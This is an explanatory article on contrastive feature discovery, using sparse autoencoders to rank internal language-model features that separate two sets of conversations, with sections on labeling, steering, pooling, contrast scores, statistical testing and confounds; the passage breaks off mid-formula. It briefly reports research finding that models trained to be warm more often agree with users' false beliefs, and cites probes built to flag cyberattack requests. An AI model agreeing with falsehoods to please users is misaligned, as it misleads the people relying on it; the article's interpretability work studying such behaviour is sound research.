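# Contrastive feature discovery: comparing internal features across two sets of model conversations

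## Internal features and the question the comparison asks

Contrastive feature discovery is a technique from interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. A researcher runs two sets of conversations that differ in some property through a language model, records which of the model's internal features are active in each set, and ranks the features by how well they tell the sets apart. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that splits the model's internal state into thousands or millions of parts, many of which a person can name.

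Suppose a researcher has 1,000 warm replies from a chatbot and 1,000 neutral ones, and wants to know which internal features differ between them. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five language models to reply more warmly and found error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than those of the original models. The warm models also agreed with users' false beliefs more often, particularly when the user expressed sadness. If the comparison shows that warmth and agreement with falsehoods involve different features, a developer might be able to keep the warmth and reduce the agreement.

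### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes something from the lists for the current token and the earlier ones, then adds the result to the current token's list. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a probability for each possible next token. An activation is the list of numbers for one token at one layer, treated as a vector $x$ with thousands of entries.

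A reply of 200 tokens therefore yields 200 activations at any chosen layer, and 1,000 such replies yield 200,000. The researcher could average the activations in each set and subtract the neutral average from the warm one. The result is a direction from neutral to warm, but it combines kind words, exclamation marks, longer sentences and whatever else differs between the sets.

Looking at single neurons, the individual units inside a network's layers, does not help much either. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) examined 50 random neurons in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet and found that they typically activated in several unrelated contexts. One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which says that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. If this hypothesis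 is right, researchers need to recover the directions.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover them. Its first half, the encoder, computes a strength $z_i$ for every feature $i$ in a large dictionary:

$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is a learned vector, $b_i$ is a learned constant, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activation from those strengths:

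$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

The vector $d_i$ is the feature's decoder direction, which the feature adds to the activation when active. A feature is one entry of the dictionary, with its own direction and a strength at each token. Many papers call a feature a "latent".

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small, on average over a great many activations:

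$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i\,\|d_i\|\,\right]$$

The first term measures how badly the SAE rebuilds the activation. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with each feature's strength and is scaled by $\lambda$. Training therefore favors using a feature only where it reduces the first term by more than it increases the second. The penalty multiplies each strength by $\|d_i\|$, the length of the decoder direction, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking all the strengths and lengthening the directions to match. In the largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained, with about 33.5 million features, fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

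*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes several other ways to make SAEs sparse, including keeping a fixed number of features per token. No SAE reconstructs the activation perfectly. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variance, and the rest is left in an error term, $\varepsilon = x - \hat{x}$. Some of what distinguishes a warm reply may be in that error term, where no feature will show it.

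### How a feature gets its label

Training gives each feature an index number but no name. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe a common way to name features. They give a language model ten random phrases that activate the feature and ten that do not, and ask what property the first ten share and the others lack. The model's answer, such as "mentions of dogs", becomes the feature's label.

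A label written from a handful of examples is a guess, but researchers can score it. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* describes how the interpretability company Goodfire scored labels for features in Meta's Llama-3-8B. A language model receives a label and two texts and has to pick the text on which the feature is active. In a harder version, it has to find one true example among three distractors, which tests whether the label distinguishes the feature from others with similar labels.

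Goodfire found that its labelling pipeline struggled with many of the most influential features, because these are often active on punctuation and on the special tokens that mark the structure of a chat. The labelling model described such features as being about punctuation and missed the information about the context that they store there. For example, a feature that is active on the full stop after a consoling sentence could represent that the reply is consoling but be labelled "full stops". Someone comparing the warm and neutral replies would then miss it when skimming a ranked list for words like "empathy".

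How strongly a feature is active also matters. Templeton and colleagues asked a language model to rate how well about 1,000 activating texts for each of four features fitted the proposed description. The fit was consistently good when the feature was strongly active, but worse when it was weakly active. Their Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, was also weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. If two sets of conversations differ only in weak activations of a feature, the difference may have little to do with the feature's label.

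### Steering and ablation

Two interventions come up throughout this subject. Steering means adding a multiple of a feature's decoder direction to the activations while the model writes:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_i$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the size of the push, and a negative value reverses its direction. Templeton and colleagues instead held the feature at a fixed strength $c$, which amounts to setting $\alpha = c - z_i$ at each token, and left the other features and the error term unchanged. When they held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest recorded strength, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge.

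Ablating a feature means removing its contribution, so that $x' = x - z_i d_i$, or setting its strength to its average value, and then measuring how the output changes. This tests whether the output depended on the feature's existing strength, while steering tests whether extra strength changes what the model writes.

### Which model does the reading

The reader model is the model whose activations the researcher records. It can be the model that wrote the replies or a different one, and this choice determines what the comparison can be about.

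In the first case, the model that wrote the replies is also the one used to record activations. A language model computes the activation at a token from that token and the ones before it, so running a finished reply back through the same model, with the same prompt, reproduces the activations it had while writing. The features that the SAE finds in those activations were part of the computation that produced the warm words, so they are candidate causes of the warmth. But if the researcher got the warm replies by instructing the model to be kind, and then leaves the instruction out when recording, the recorded activations no longer match the ones the model had while writing.

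A candidate feature may not have caused the model's behavior. Once the model has written "I'm so sorry to hear that", any feature that detects condolences will become active on those words, whether or not it helped produce them.

The other arrangement uses a separate model as the reader. Jiang and colleagues read everything with Llama 3.3 70B and an SAE of 65,536 features, including replies from Grok-4, GPT-5 and other models. In a test close to the warm and neutral case, they had GPT-4o rewrite 500 chatbot replies in 13 tones, including "friendly-and-personable", and compared the rewrites with the originals. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used the same arrangement on transcripts of the board game Diplomacy. A version of Qwen3-235B played the games while in training, and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model,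 with an SAE of about 262,000 features, read the transcripts.

The features serve here as tags on a text, so the method needs no access to the internals of the model that wrote it, and one reader model can process the output of any number of models. But the tags describe only the text. If a Llama feature for friendliness is stronger in GPT-4o's rewrites, then the rewrites are friendly in a way that activates that feature in Llama. GPT-4o may have no corresponding feature, or it may have several. Steering Llama with the feature would not settle this, because it would test only the feature's effect on Llama.

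To draw conclusions about the model that wrote a text, a researcher has to test that model. Jiang and colleagues used an SAE to find that, in the training data of a model named Tulu-3, maths prompts tended to go with replies containing "I hope it is correct". They then tested Tulu-3 on new prompts, varying the features that seemed to matter, and found that it had learned to produce the phrase.

### Three claims about one feature

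The catalogue that Templeton and colleagues published for Claude 3 Sonnet includes a feature with the label "Expressions of empathy or relating to someone else's experience". Suppose a feature like that comes out at the top of the warm and neutral ranking. A reader might take the result to support any of these:

- The feature separates the sets. It is stronger, or active more often, in the warm replies than in the neutral ones.
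- The feature represents the property. It tracks warmth itself, and not something that merely accompanies warmth in these 2,000 replies.
- The feature drives the behaviour. The model writes warmly in part because the feature is active.

People easily slide from one to the next. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed, often because of verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates". This was a pilot study, and the count depends on how strictly one reads those verbs, so the finding is more about wording than about wrong results.

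Separation is the easiest of the three to establish, since it concerns only how strengths are distributed over texts. The researcher should still confirm it on replies not used in the ranking, because with 65,536 features and a test with a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, about 66 features would pass by chance.

Showing that a feature represents warmth requires texts in which warmth appears without its usual companions, or they appear without warmth. Jiang and colleagues cite a feature from earlier work that predicted whether a person or an AI had written a text, and that was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. It separated the two sets, but nobody would say that it represented authorship. Templeton and colleagues ran this kind of test on a feature that was active on a misspelled variable name, "rihgt", in Python code. The feature was inactive on typos in English prose,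 but active on similar bugs in two other programming languages and on division by zero, where nothing is misspelled. They concluded that it represents errors in code.

Researchers disagree about how much of this testing is enough. Joshi and colleagues argue that neither a label that predicts activity nor a successful intervention can establish precisely what a feature means. They ask for counterfactual evidence of what the model would have done on the same input had the activation been different, and they concede that this is exceptionally difficult to get. Lamsiyah and colleagues instead grade the evidence for a label, treating selected examples as weak support, correct predictions on unseen texts as better, and success on near misses and counterexamples as better still. The graded standard looks like the usable one for comparing chatbot replies, because a researcher can meet it step by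 step and report how far they got.

To show that a feature drives behaviour, a researcher has to change the feature and observe the output, a requirement that *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) states in general terms. Templeton and colleagues found that their code-error feature was active on bugs, but this didn't show what effect the feature had. They therefore held it at a high strength while the model processed correct code, and the model produced a false error message.

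How strongly a feature activates is a poor guide to how much it affects the output. On two prompts that Templeton and colleagues examined in full, the correlation between a feature's activity and the effect of ablating it was only .12. On one of these, which asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effect. The feature for the Los Angeles Lakers did affect the output but ranked 70th by activity. This evidence comes from only two prompts, and Templeton and colleagues call the Bryant example somewhat cherry-picked. Goodfire reports a compatible finding from wider use, though, that some features were easy to steer with while others that looked very similar had little or no effect.

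A successful intervention can also be weaker evidence than it seems. If steering with the empathy feature makes neutral replies warm, adding that direction is sufficient to produce warmth, but the 1,000 warm replies may have been produced another way. Ablating the feature while the model writes those replies is a more direct test. However, Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a model with redundant pathways can produce the same behavior without a feature it normally uses, so a reply that stays warm after the ablation does not rule out the feature's role in the original reply.

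## Turning two sets of conversations into a ranked list of features

The method descends from the steering vector, a direction that researchers compute by subtracting activations and then use to steer a model. An early recipe, Activation Addition, needs only one pair of prompts. As *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes it, the researcher runs both prompts through the model, records the activations at one layer and subtracts one from the other. A single pair is a noisy basis, because two prompts differ in their wording as well as in the property of interest. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, note that the recipe did not work consistently across behaviors and was sensitive to the choice of prompts. They averaged over hundreds of pairs instead:

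$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c^+,\,c^-)\in D}\left[a_L(p,c^+) - a_L(p,c^-)\right]$$

Here $p$ is a multiple-choice question, $c^+$ is the letter of the answer that shows the behavior, $c^-$ is the letter of the other answer, and $a_L$ is the activation at layer $L$ on the answer letter. Everything before the letter is the same within a pair and cancels, but the activations still always split by whether the letter was A or B. Averaging over pairs removes this difference only if the answer showing the behavior is A about as often as B.

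When the examples do not come in pairs, researchers subtract the average activation of one set from the average of the other. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes a common fallback for when there is no natural second set: subtracting the average of the whole dataset from the average of the examples with the property. If a share $q$ of the dataset has the property, the result is $(1-q)$ times the difference between the averages of examples with and without it, so it has the same direction but is shorter.

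An SAE splits this difference into parts that a person can name. Each activation equals $b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i + \varepsilon$, so the difference between the two averages is

$$\bar{x}^{+} - \bar{x}^{-} = \sum_i \left(\bar{z}_i^{+} - \bar{z}_i^{-}\right) d_i + \left(\bar{\varepsilon}^{+} - \bar{\varepsilon}^{-}\right)$$

The constant $b_{\text{dec}}$ cancels, and each feature contributes its decoder direction multiplied by the difference between its average strengths in the two sets. The researcher can sort the features by that difference or by a better score.

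*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) is an early example of such a search. It scored every SAE feature in every layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, by how well it separated prompts about entities known to the model from prompts about unknown ones. It then ranked the features by their lowest score across several types of entity, to avoid choosing a feature that works for only one type.

Goodfire turned contrastive search into a product. Its early guide for Llama 3 8B describes a search that takes two sets of chats, one showing unwanted behavior and the other wanted behavior, and returns features for each. In December 2024, according to Contrary Research, the company launched Ember, a hosted service that supported Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. Ember's `contrast()` function, documented in the guide *Accessing Features*, takes two lists of conversations and returns the top five features for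 each by default. Neither guide gives the formula behind the ranking.

### What the second set removes

Without the second set, a list of the most active features in the warm replies would consist mostly of features unrelated to warmth. Goodfire's guide lists the ten most active features for the greeting "Hola amigo" and the reply "Hola!". Four of them concern the structure of a chat, including the second most active, "The model's turn to speak in multilingual conversations". Features like this are active in neutral replies too, so subtracting the neutral set brings their scores close to zero.

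The subtraction removes only what the two sets share, so unintended differences between them can also affect the ranking. The guide's example of contrastive search compares a plain reply, "I am a helpful assistant. How can I help you?", with a joke about an alligator. The top feature for the joke side is "The model is telling a joke or offering to tell one", as intended, but the third is "The user's turn to speak in a conversation", probably because the code enters the plain reply as an assistant message and the joke as a user message. Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) warn in *AutoLexSteer* that the two sets often also differ in length, syntax and answer format, and that the result may reflect those differences.

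The choice of second set also determines what the comparison measures. If the researcher contrasts warm replies with cold ones, both warmth features and rudeness features will separate the sets. Neutral replies are better for finding out what warmth adds.

### Layer and tokens

The choice of layer often depends on which layers have a trained SAE. Jiang and colleagues, for example, used layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B. When there is a choice, researchers tend to prefer the middle of the network or somewhat later. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of each feature's total activation fell on its top 30 tokens. In Gemma-3-4B this share was lower in the middle layers than in the early or late ones, so features in the middle layers depended less on particular words. Panickssery and colleagues found that activations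 for refusing and complying answers in Llama 2 7B Chat separated suddenly at layer 10, and that steering worked best around layer 13. Comparing warm and neutral replies in the first few layers would therefore probably find features for individual kind words.

The researcher must also decide which tokens to record. Steering research often uses one token per example. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) uses the last token because attention has by then brought in information from all the earlier text. But one token captures little of a 200-token reply, and SAE comparisons usually record every token.

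*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) points out that an activation depends on both its token and its context. The word "sorry" contributes much the same thing to an activation in a condolence as in an error message, but the surrounding text differs. The paper's method pairs each activation from one set with the most similar activation from the other and subtracts, which cancels most of the word's contribution and leaves the difference in context. A feature comparison could do something similar by comparing full stops in one set only with full stops in the other. A feature that represents a sentence's tone at its final punctuation mark would then stand out more clearly.

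It is harder to choose between reply tokens and prompt tokens. Features on reply tokens may merely reflect words the model has already written, a problem that prompt tokens avoid because they come before the reply. However, if the same prompts produced both sets, prompt tokens are useless for the comparison. Their activations are the same whichever reply follows, so every contrast score is zero.

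Including prompt tokens in the comparison can help when the prompts differ, for instance when an instruction to be kind preceded the warm replies. However, some of the top features will then respond to the instruction's wording. A good compromise is to use the special tokens at the end of the prompt that open the model's turn. These tokens are the same in both sets, but their activations can reflect the instruction. A feature that differs there does so before the model writes its first warm word, so it is a more plausible cause of the warmth than a feature found on the words of the reply. It may still represent the instruction without influencing the reply.

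### Pooling

Each feature now has a strength at every recorded token, but the researcher needs one number per feature for each conversation. Reducing the strengths to one number is called pooling, and the pooling method can change which conversation scores higher. Suppose two replies have ten tokens each. The feature has strength 6 on one token of reply A, strength 2 on five tokens of reply B, and zero on the rest. Reply A has the higher maximum (6 against 2), but reply B has the higher mean (1 against 0.6).

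| Pooling | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum strength | 6 | 2 |
| Mean strength | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Share of tokens on which the feature is active | 10% | 50% |
| Active at least once | yes | yes |

The maximum favors a feature that activates strongly, even if only once, such as one for an opening condolence. Ma and colleagues chose it to keep the most salient moment of a text and reduce the influence of repetition and length, although a longer reply still has more chances to reach a high maximum. The mean suits a property spread over the whole reply, such as a gentle tone, but it dilutes the effect of a single warm sentence in a long technical answer. Goodfire offered both in Ember's tool for inspecting conversations, along with the sum and a count of the tokens on which the feature is active, which was the default.

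Jiang and colleagues take each feature's maximum activation in a text and record only whether the feature is active. The result for a whole set is easy to explain because it is the share of conversations with the feature. But this method counts weak and strong activations equally, and the labels of SAE features tend to fit weak activations less well. A researcher can require a minimum strength before counting a feature as active, as long as they choose that minimum before looking at the ranking.

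### Contrast scores

A contrast score compares the pooled numbers from the two sets. The simplest is the difference in frequency. If feature $i$ is active in $k_i^+$ of $n^+$ warm replies and $k_i^-$ of $n^-$ neutral ones, then

$$\Delta f_i = \frac{k_i^+}{n^+} - \frac{k_i^-}{n^-}$$

Jiang and colleagues rank features by the difference in their frequency between sets. When there are more than two sets, they subtract the highest frequency in any other set from the frequency in the target set, so a feature scores well only if it is more common in the target set than in every other. This method ranks features higher when many conversations share them, regardless of how strongly the features activate.

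Cohen's $d$ uses the pooled strengths $a_i$ themselves. It divides the difference between the averages by the typical spread within the sets:

$$d_i = \frac{\bar{a}_i^+ - \bar{a}_i^-}{s_i}, \qquad s_i = \sqrt{\frac{(n^+-1)(s_i^+)^2 + (n^--1)(s_i^-)^2}{n^+ + n^- - 2}}$$

where $s_i^+$ and $s_i^-$ are the standard deviations in each set. It rewards differences that are large compared with the ordinary variation from reply to reply. By convention 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Ma and colleagues ranked features by $d$ when they compared texts containing step-by-step reasoning with general web text. Across their main models and layers, the top 100 features had an average $d$ between 0.675 and 1.043. As *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes in a different setting, $d$ measures how cleanly two groups separate, and says nothing about how much the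 difference matters.

ROC-AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen warm reply has a higher pooled strength than a randomly chosen neutral one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUC}_i = P(a_i^+ > a_i^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(a_i^+ = a_i^-)$$

An AUC of 0.5 means the feature separates the two sets no better than chance, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. AUC depends only on the order of the strengths, so a few extreme values cannot dominate it. It is higher for features that help sort the whole collection and lower for rare features, because two replies that both lack the feature count as a tie.

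These preferences can change the ranking. Suppose one feature is active in 420 of 1,000 warm replies and 300 of 1,000 neutral ones, while a rarer feature is active in 50 warm replies and no neutral ones. Treating each reply as 1 if the feature is active and 0 if not gives:

| Score | 420 against 300 | 50 against 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in frequency | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Cohen's $d$ | 0.25 | 0.32 |
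| ROC-AUC | 0.56 | 0.525 |

Cohen's $d$ ranks the rare feature higher, and the other two scores rank the common one higher. The common feature is more useful for learning what warm replies are generally like. But the rare one might represent a particular phrase of sympathy that the model uses only when it is being warm, which would interest a researcher looking for odd habits. Ma and colleagues also tried the ratio of the two frequencies, which favors rare features even more strongly. They got similar results with all three of their scores, but they were comparing very different kinds of text. For subtler contrasts, it seems wise to look at more than one ranking.

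### Could chance produce the difference?

Take the common feature, active in 42% of warm replies and 30% of neutral ones. If it had no real connection with warmth, how surprising would that gap be? A standard test divides the gap by its standard error, the amount by which it would typically vary from sample to sample:

$$z = \frac{f^+ - f^-}{\sqrt{f(1-f)\left(\frac{1}{n^+}+\frac{1}{n^-}\right)}}$$

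Here $f^+$ and $f^-$ are the two frequencies, and $f$ is the frequency across both sets combined, 36%. The standard error is about 0.0215, so $z$ is about 5.6. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about twice in 100 million tries.

With a tenth of the data (42 of 100 warm replies against 30 of 100 neutral ones), the gap is still 12 points, but $z$ falls to about 1.8. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large roughly one time in 13. With 10,000 replies in each set, $z$ would be nearly 18, but the feature would separate warm replies from neutral ones no better. Because $z$ grows with the amount of data, researchers should report it next to an effect size such as $d$.

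The calculation assumes that the 2,000 replies are independent. If each prompt produced one warm and one neutral reply, they are not, and the researcher can do better by comparing the two replies to each prompt. Say the feature is active in both replies for 250 prompts, in neither for 530, only in the warm reply for 170 and only in the neutral reply for 50. The totals are the same as before, 420 and 300. The first 780 prompts contain no evidence about which side has the feature more often, so McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no data, uses only the other 220:

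$$z = \frac{170 - 50}{\sqrt{170 + 50}} \approx 8.1$$

The paired test gains from comparing replies to the same prompt. A question about a bereavement may activate the feature whatever the tone of the reply, and pairing removes that source of variation. If two replies to the same prompt were no more alike than replies to different prompts, the feature would be active only in the warm reply in about 294 pairs and only in the neutral reply in about 174. The paired test would then give about 5.5, almost the same as the unpaired test.

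When a feature is measured by strength instead of as a yes-or-no value, the researcher subtracts the neutral reply's pooled strength from the warm reply's for each prompt, then divides the average difference by its standard error. Goodfire uses scores of this kind in a tool for examining preference data, in which each prompt has a chosen and a rejected response. According to the tool's notes, its $z$ values are inflated because the pairs are not independent, and they should be used only for ranking. The same problem arises if 1,000 pairs of replies come from only 100 prompts, since ten answers to the same question provide much less evidence than one answer to each of ten questions.

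### Testing 65,536 features at once

A $z$ of 1.8 would be weak evidence even for a single feature chosen in advance, and it is close to worthless for one picked from the top of a ranking. If none of 65,536 features really differed between the two sets, about 655 would still pass a test at $p < 0.01$, and about 5,000 would have a $z$ at least as far from zero as 1.8. These are upper estimates, because features that are never active in either set cannot pass, but many others would still pass by chance.

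The crudest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false positive below 5%, each feature needs $p < 0.05/65{,}536$, or about 0.0000008, which corresponds to a $z$ of about 5. The feature with counts of 420 and 300 passes. With only 100 replies in each set, a feature active in 30 neutral replies would need to be active in about 65 warm ones. Searching three layers instead of one triples the number of tests but raises the $z$ threshold only to about 5.2. Collecting too few conversations therefore reduces the chance of detecting a real difference much more than searching too many features does.

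Researchers who can tolerate some mistakes often control the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false positives among the features they select. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) does this with knockoffs. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature that keeps its statistical relations to the other features but has no connection of its own with the labels. The procedure selects a feature only if it predicts the labels clearly better than its copy does. It selected 129 of 512 features from Pythia-70M, a very small language model, as related to the sentiment of 4,096 sentences. The target rate was 10%, so about 13 of the 129 may be false positives. The paper also reports 77.4% accuracy for a classifier using only these features, but that was measured on the classifier's training sentences, so it is poor evidence of how well the features would predict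 sentiment in new text.

A control with shuffled labels requires fewer assumptions. The researcher randomly assigns the labels "warm" and "neutral" to the replies, recomputes the scores of all 65,536 features and records the highest. After 1,000 shuffles, they can see how high the top score usually gets by chance, and keep only the features whose scores with the true labels exceed 95% of those maxima. If the replies come in pairs, each shuffle should swap labels only within a pair. Unlike the Bonferroni threshold, this one accounts for the many features that tend to be active together and so amount to fewer separate tests. But shuffling protects only against chance, so if the warm replies are longer, features for length can still pass the threshold.

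Held-out confirmation means ranking the features on one part of the data and testing the best of them on the rest. With 500 pairs for ranking and 500 for confirmation, a researcher who tests the top 20 features needs to correct for only 20 tests, so a $z$ of about 3 is enough. The 420-against-300 feature should reach a $z$ of about 4 on the held-out half, even without the paired test. All replies to one prompt need to go in the same half, because otherwise the second half will partly repeat the first.

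The held-out score also estimates the size of the difference better. Features reach the top of a ranking partly through luck, so the scores used to rank them are usually too high. Goodfire's tool uses a much weaker check. It splits the data in two and marks whether a difference has the same sign in both halves. A feature with no real difference would pass about half the time.

### Inspecting the list

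Once the ranking has passed these checks, someone has to read the texts behind it, because a feature's label can mislead even when the ranking is right. Jiang and colleagues tested their method on chatbot replies rewritten in known tones and on film descriptions with known genres. They used GPT-5 to score how well the labels of the top five features matched the true difference, with 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for an unrelated one. The averages were 0.8 for tones and 0.75 for genres. One of the top features for an "organized" tone was labeled "Q/A transition points in educational content", which makes sense only after looking at where in the replies the feature was active.

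For comparisons without a known answer, Jiang and colleagues wrote new labels for the top 200 features and had a language model condense them into at most ten hypotheses. A second model then judged whether each reply had the proposed property, which tests the description in words without relying on the feature. For the warm replies, a researcher would read the texts in each set where a candidate feature is most active, and some warm replies where it is inactive.

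Goodfire found that a simple version of contrastive search returned many spurious features, so it had users describe what they were looking for and sorted the results by how well each feature's label matched the description. This is sensible for someone who wants a feature for steering a chatbot to be funnier. It suits discovery less well, because it moves the features that fit the user's expectations to the top. If the feature that best separates warm replies from neutral ones is labelled "full stops", a search for "empathy" will push it down the list.

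## Matching the two sets on topic, length and prompt

A confound is a difference between the two sets, other than the one being studied, that could explain a contrast score. For example, if the warm replies came mostly from casual chats and the neutral ones from coding help, a feature for programming could pass every check against chance but have nothing to do with warmth. The usual remedy is to compare matched pairs, in which the two conversations are alike in everything except the property being studied.

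### Topic

Suppose a feature is active in 60% of coding chats and 10% of casual chats, whatever their tone. Coding chats make up 80% of the neutral set and 20% of the warm set. The feature's overall frequencies are then

$$f^- = 0.8\times 0.6 + 0.2\times 0.1 = 0.50, \qquad f^+ = 0.2\times 0.6 + 0.8\times 0.1 = 0.20$$

Within each topic, coding and casual, the feature is equally common in warm and neutral replies. But with 1,000 replies in each set, the overall gap is 14 standard errors wide, so a researcher who didn't compare within topics might conclude that warmth suppresses the feature.

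The false gap is the 60-point difference in the share of coding chats multiplied by the 50-point difference in how often the feature is active in each topic. A much smaller imbalance can still produce a statistically significant gap. If coding chats make up 55% of one set and 45% of the other, the feature's activity rate will differ by 5 points. With 1,000 replies in each set, $z$ is about 2.3, too low to be significant after correcting for 65,536 features. With 10,000, it is about 7.4, well above the threshold, so collecting more data makes a confound look more convincing.

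An imbalance can also hide a real effect. Suppose warmth makes the feature 10 points more common in both topics, so that it is active in 70% of warm coding chats and 20% of warm casual ones. With the original mix of topics, the feature is active in 30% of the warm set and 50% of the neutral set, so warmth appears to make it less common.

Topic features also tend to be active together. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an SAE variant whose features formed groups around subjects such as sports, clinical studies and family. Features in the same group were active near each other far more often than expected by chance. The features that usually occurred with a given feature were also more active when a new document continued the previous document's subject than when the subject changed. Randomly chosen features showed no such difference. One imbalance in topic can therefore fill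 the top of a ranking with dozens of related features, which may look like independent evidence for a finding even though they all come from that imbalance.

### Length

Two sets of replies often differ in length even when the prompts are the same. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) reports average lengths of 164, 161 and 132 characters for summaries from three versions of a model. Replies that people like also tend to be longer. In *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), the responses people chose were slightly longer on average than the ones they rejected. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that length carried more weight in participants' ratings than any other feature of a response. Comparing liked replies with disliked ones therefore partly means comparing long replies with short ones.

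A longer reply gives every feature more chances to be active. If a feature is active on a share $p$ of tokens purely by chance, the probability that it is active at least once in $n$ tokens is

$$P(\text{active at least once}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is one token in 1,000, the probability that a reply contains the feature is about 18% for a 200-token reply and 55% for an 800-token reply. The formula treats tokens as independent, but features are often active on several neighboring tokens. If the active tokens come in bursts of five, the probabilities fall to about 4% and 15%, but the longer reply is almost four times as likely to contain the feature.

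Maximum pooling has the same problem, because a maximum exceeds a threshold whenever at least one token does. Raising the threshold doesn't help. If only one token in 10,000 exceeds it by chance, about 2% of the short replies and 8% of the long ones will contain such a token. Both percentages are lower than before, but their ratio is higher.

Differences in length can affect the frequency rankings of Jiang and colleagues. They kept every text below 2,048 tokens because of a limit in the service they used, but a 200-token reply could still be compared with an 800-token one.

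The other ways of measuring a feature have their own drawbacks, as two examples show. One is the chance feature above, and the other is a feature for closing lines such as "Let me know how it goes", which is active on exactly one token at the end of every reply. Neither is related to the difference between the sets, so an ideal measure would give each the same value for short and long replies.

| Measure | Chance feature, 200 tokens | Chance feature, 800 tokens | Closing feature, 200 tokens | Closing feature, 800 tokens |
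|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active at least once | 18% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| Mean share of active tokens | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.125% |
| Active in the first 200 tokens | 18% | 18% | 100% | 0% |
| Active in a random 100-token chunk | 9.5% | 9.5% | 50% | 12.5% |

Mean pooling treats the chance feature correctly but makes the closing feature look four times as strong in short replies. Truncating every reply to 200 tokens discards the end of the long ones. Cutting replies into chunks of equal length avoids favoring the beginning, but a chunk from a short reply is more likely to contain the opening or the closing. The researcher also has to run the whole reply through the reader model before cutting it, because a chunk's activations depend on its context. Chunks from the same reply are also not independent observations.

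These effects can be very large for probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on very long prompts. A probe that averaged over tokens missed 14% of the short attacks but 99% of the long ones. Another, which relied on maximum scores, raised false alarms on about 1% of ordinary short prompts and 82% of long ones. The long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, so both problems will be much milder in chat replies.

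The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose for further work averages the scores within every window of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) introduced this method. The probe missed 3% of the long attacks and raised false alarms on about 1% of the long ordinary prompts. In a feature comparison, using windows like this would reduce the effect of a single stray activation without diluting a warm sentence in a long reply. Longer replies would still contain more windows, and so have more chances to produce a high average.

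At ordinary lengths, maximum pooling may still be better. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) used probes to detect false statements in long answers, and maximum pooling beat mean pooling in all six conditions. For one model, the gap grew from 8.1 points with a limit of 256 tokens to 12.1 with a limit of 1,024. But the two settings also differed in their prompts and proportions of false answers, so length may not explain the growth.

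It seems sensible to rank features by both their maximum and their mean activation in each reply. If the warm replies are longer, the maximum tends to exaggerate how much stronger a feature is in them, and the mean tends to understate it for features that appear once per reply. If a feature is clearly stronger in the warm replies on both measures, the difference is harder to explain by length.

Researchers can also adjust for length after the fact. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes a regression that predicts which of two summaries people prefer from the models that wrote them and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero gives an estimate of the preference between summaries of equal length. For a feature $i$ and a pair of replies to prompt $j$, the equivalent is

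$$a_{ij}^+ - a_{ij}^- = \beta_i + \gamma_i \log\frac{n_j^+}{n_j^-} + e_{ij}$$

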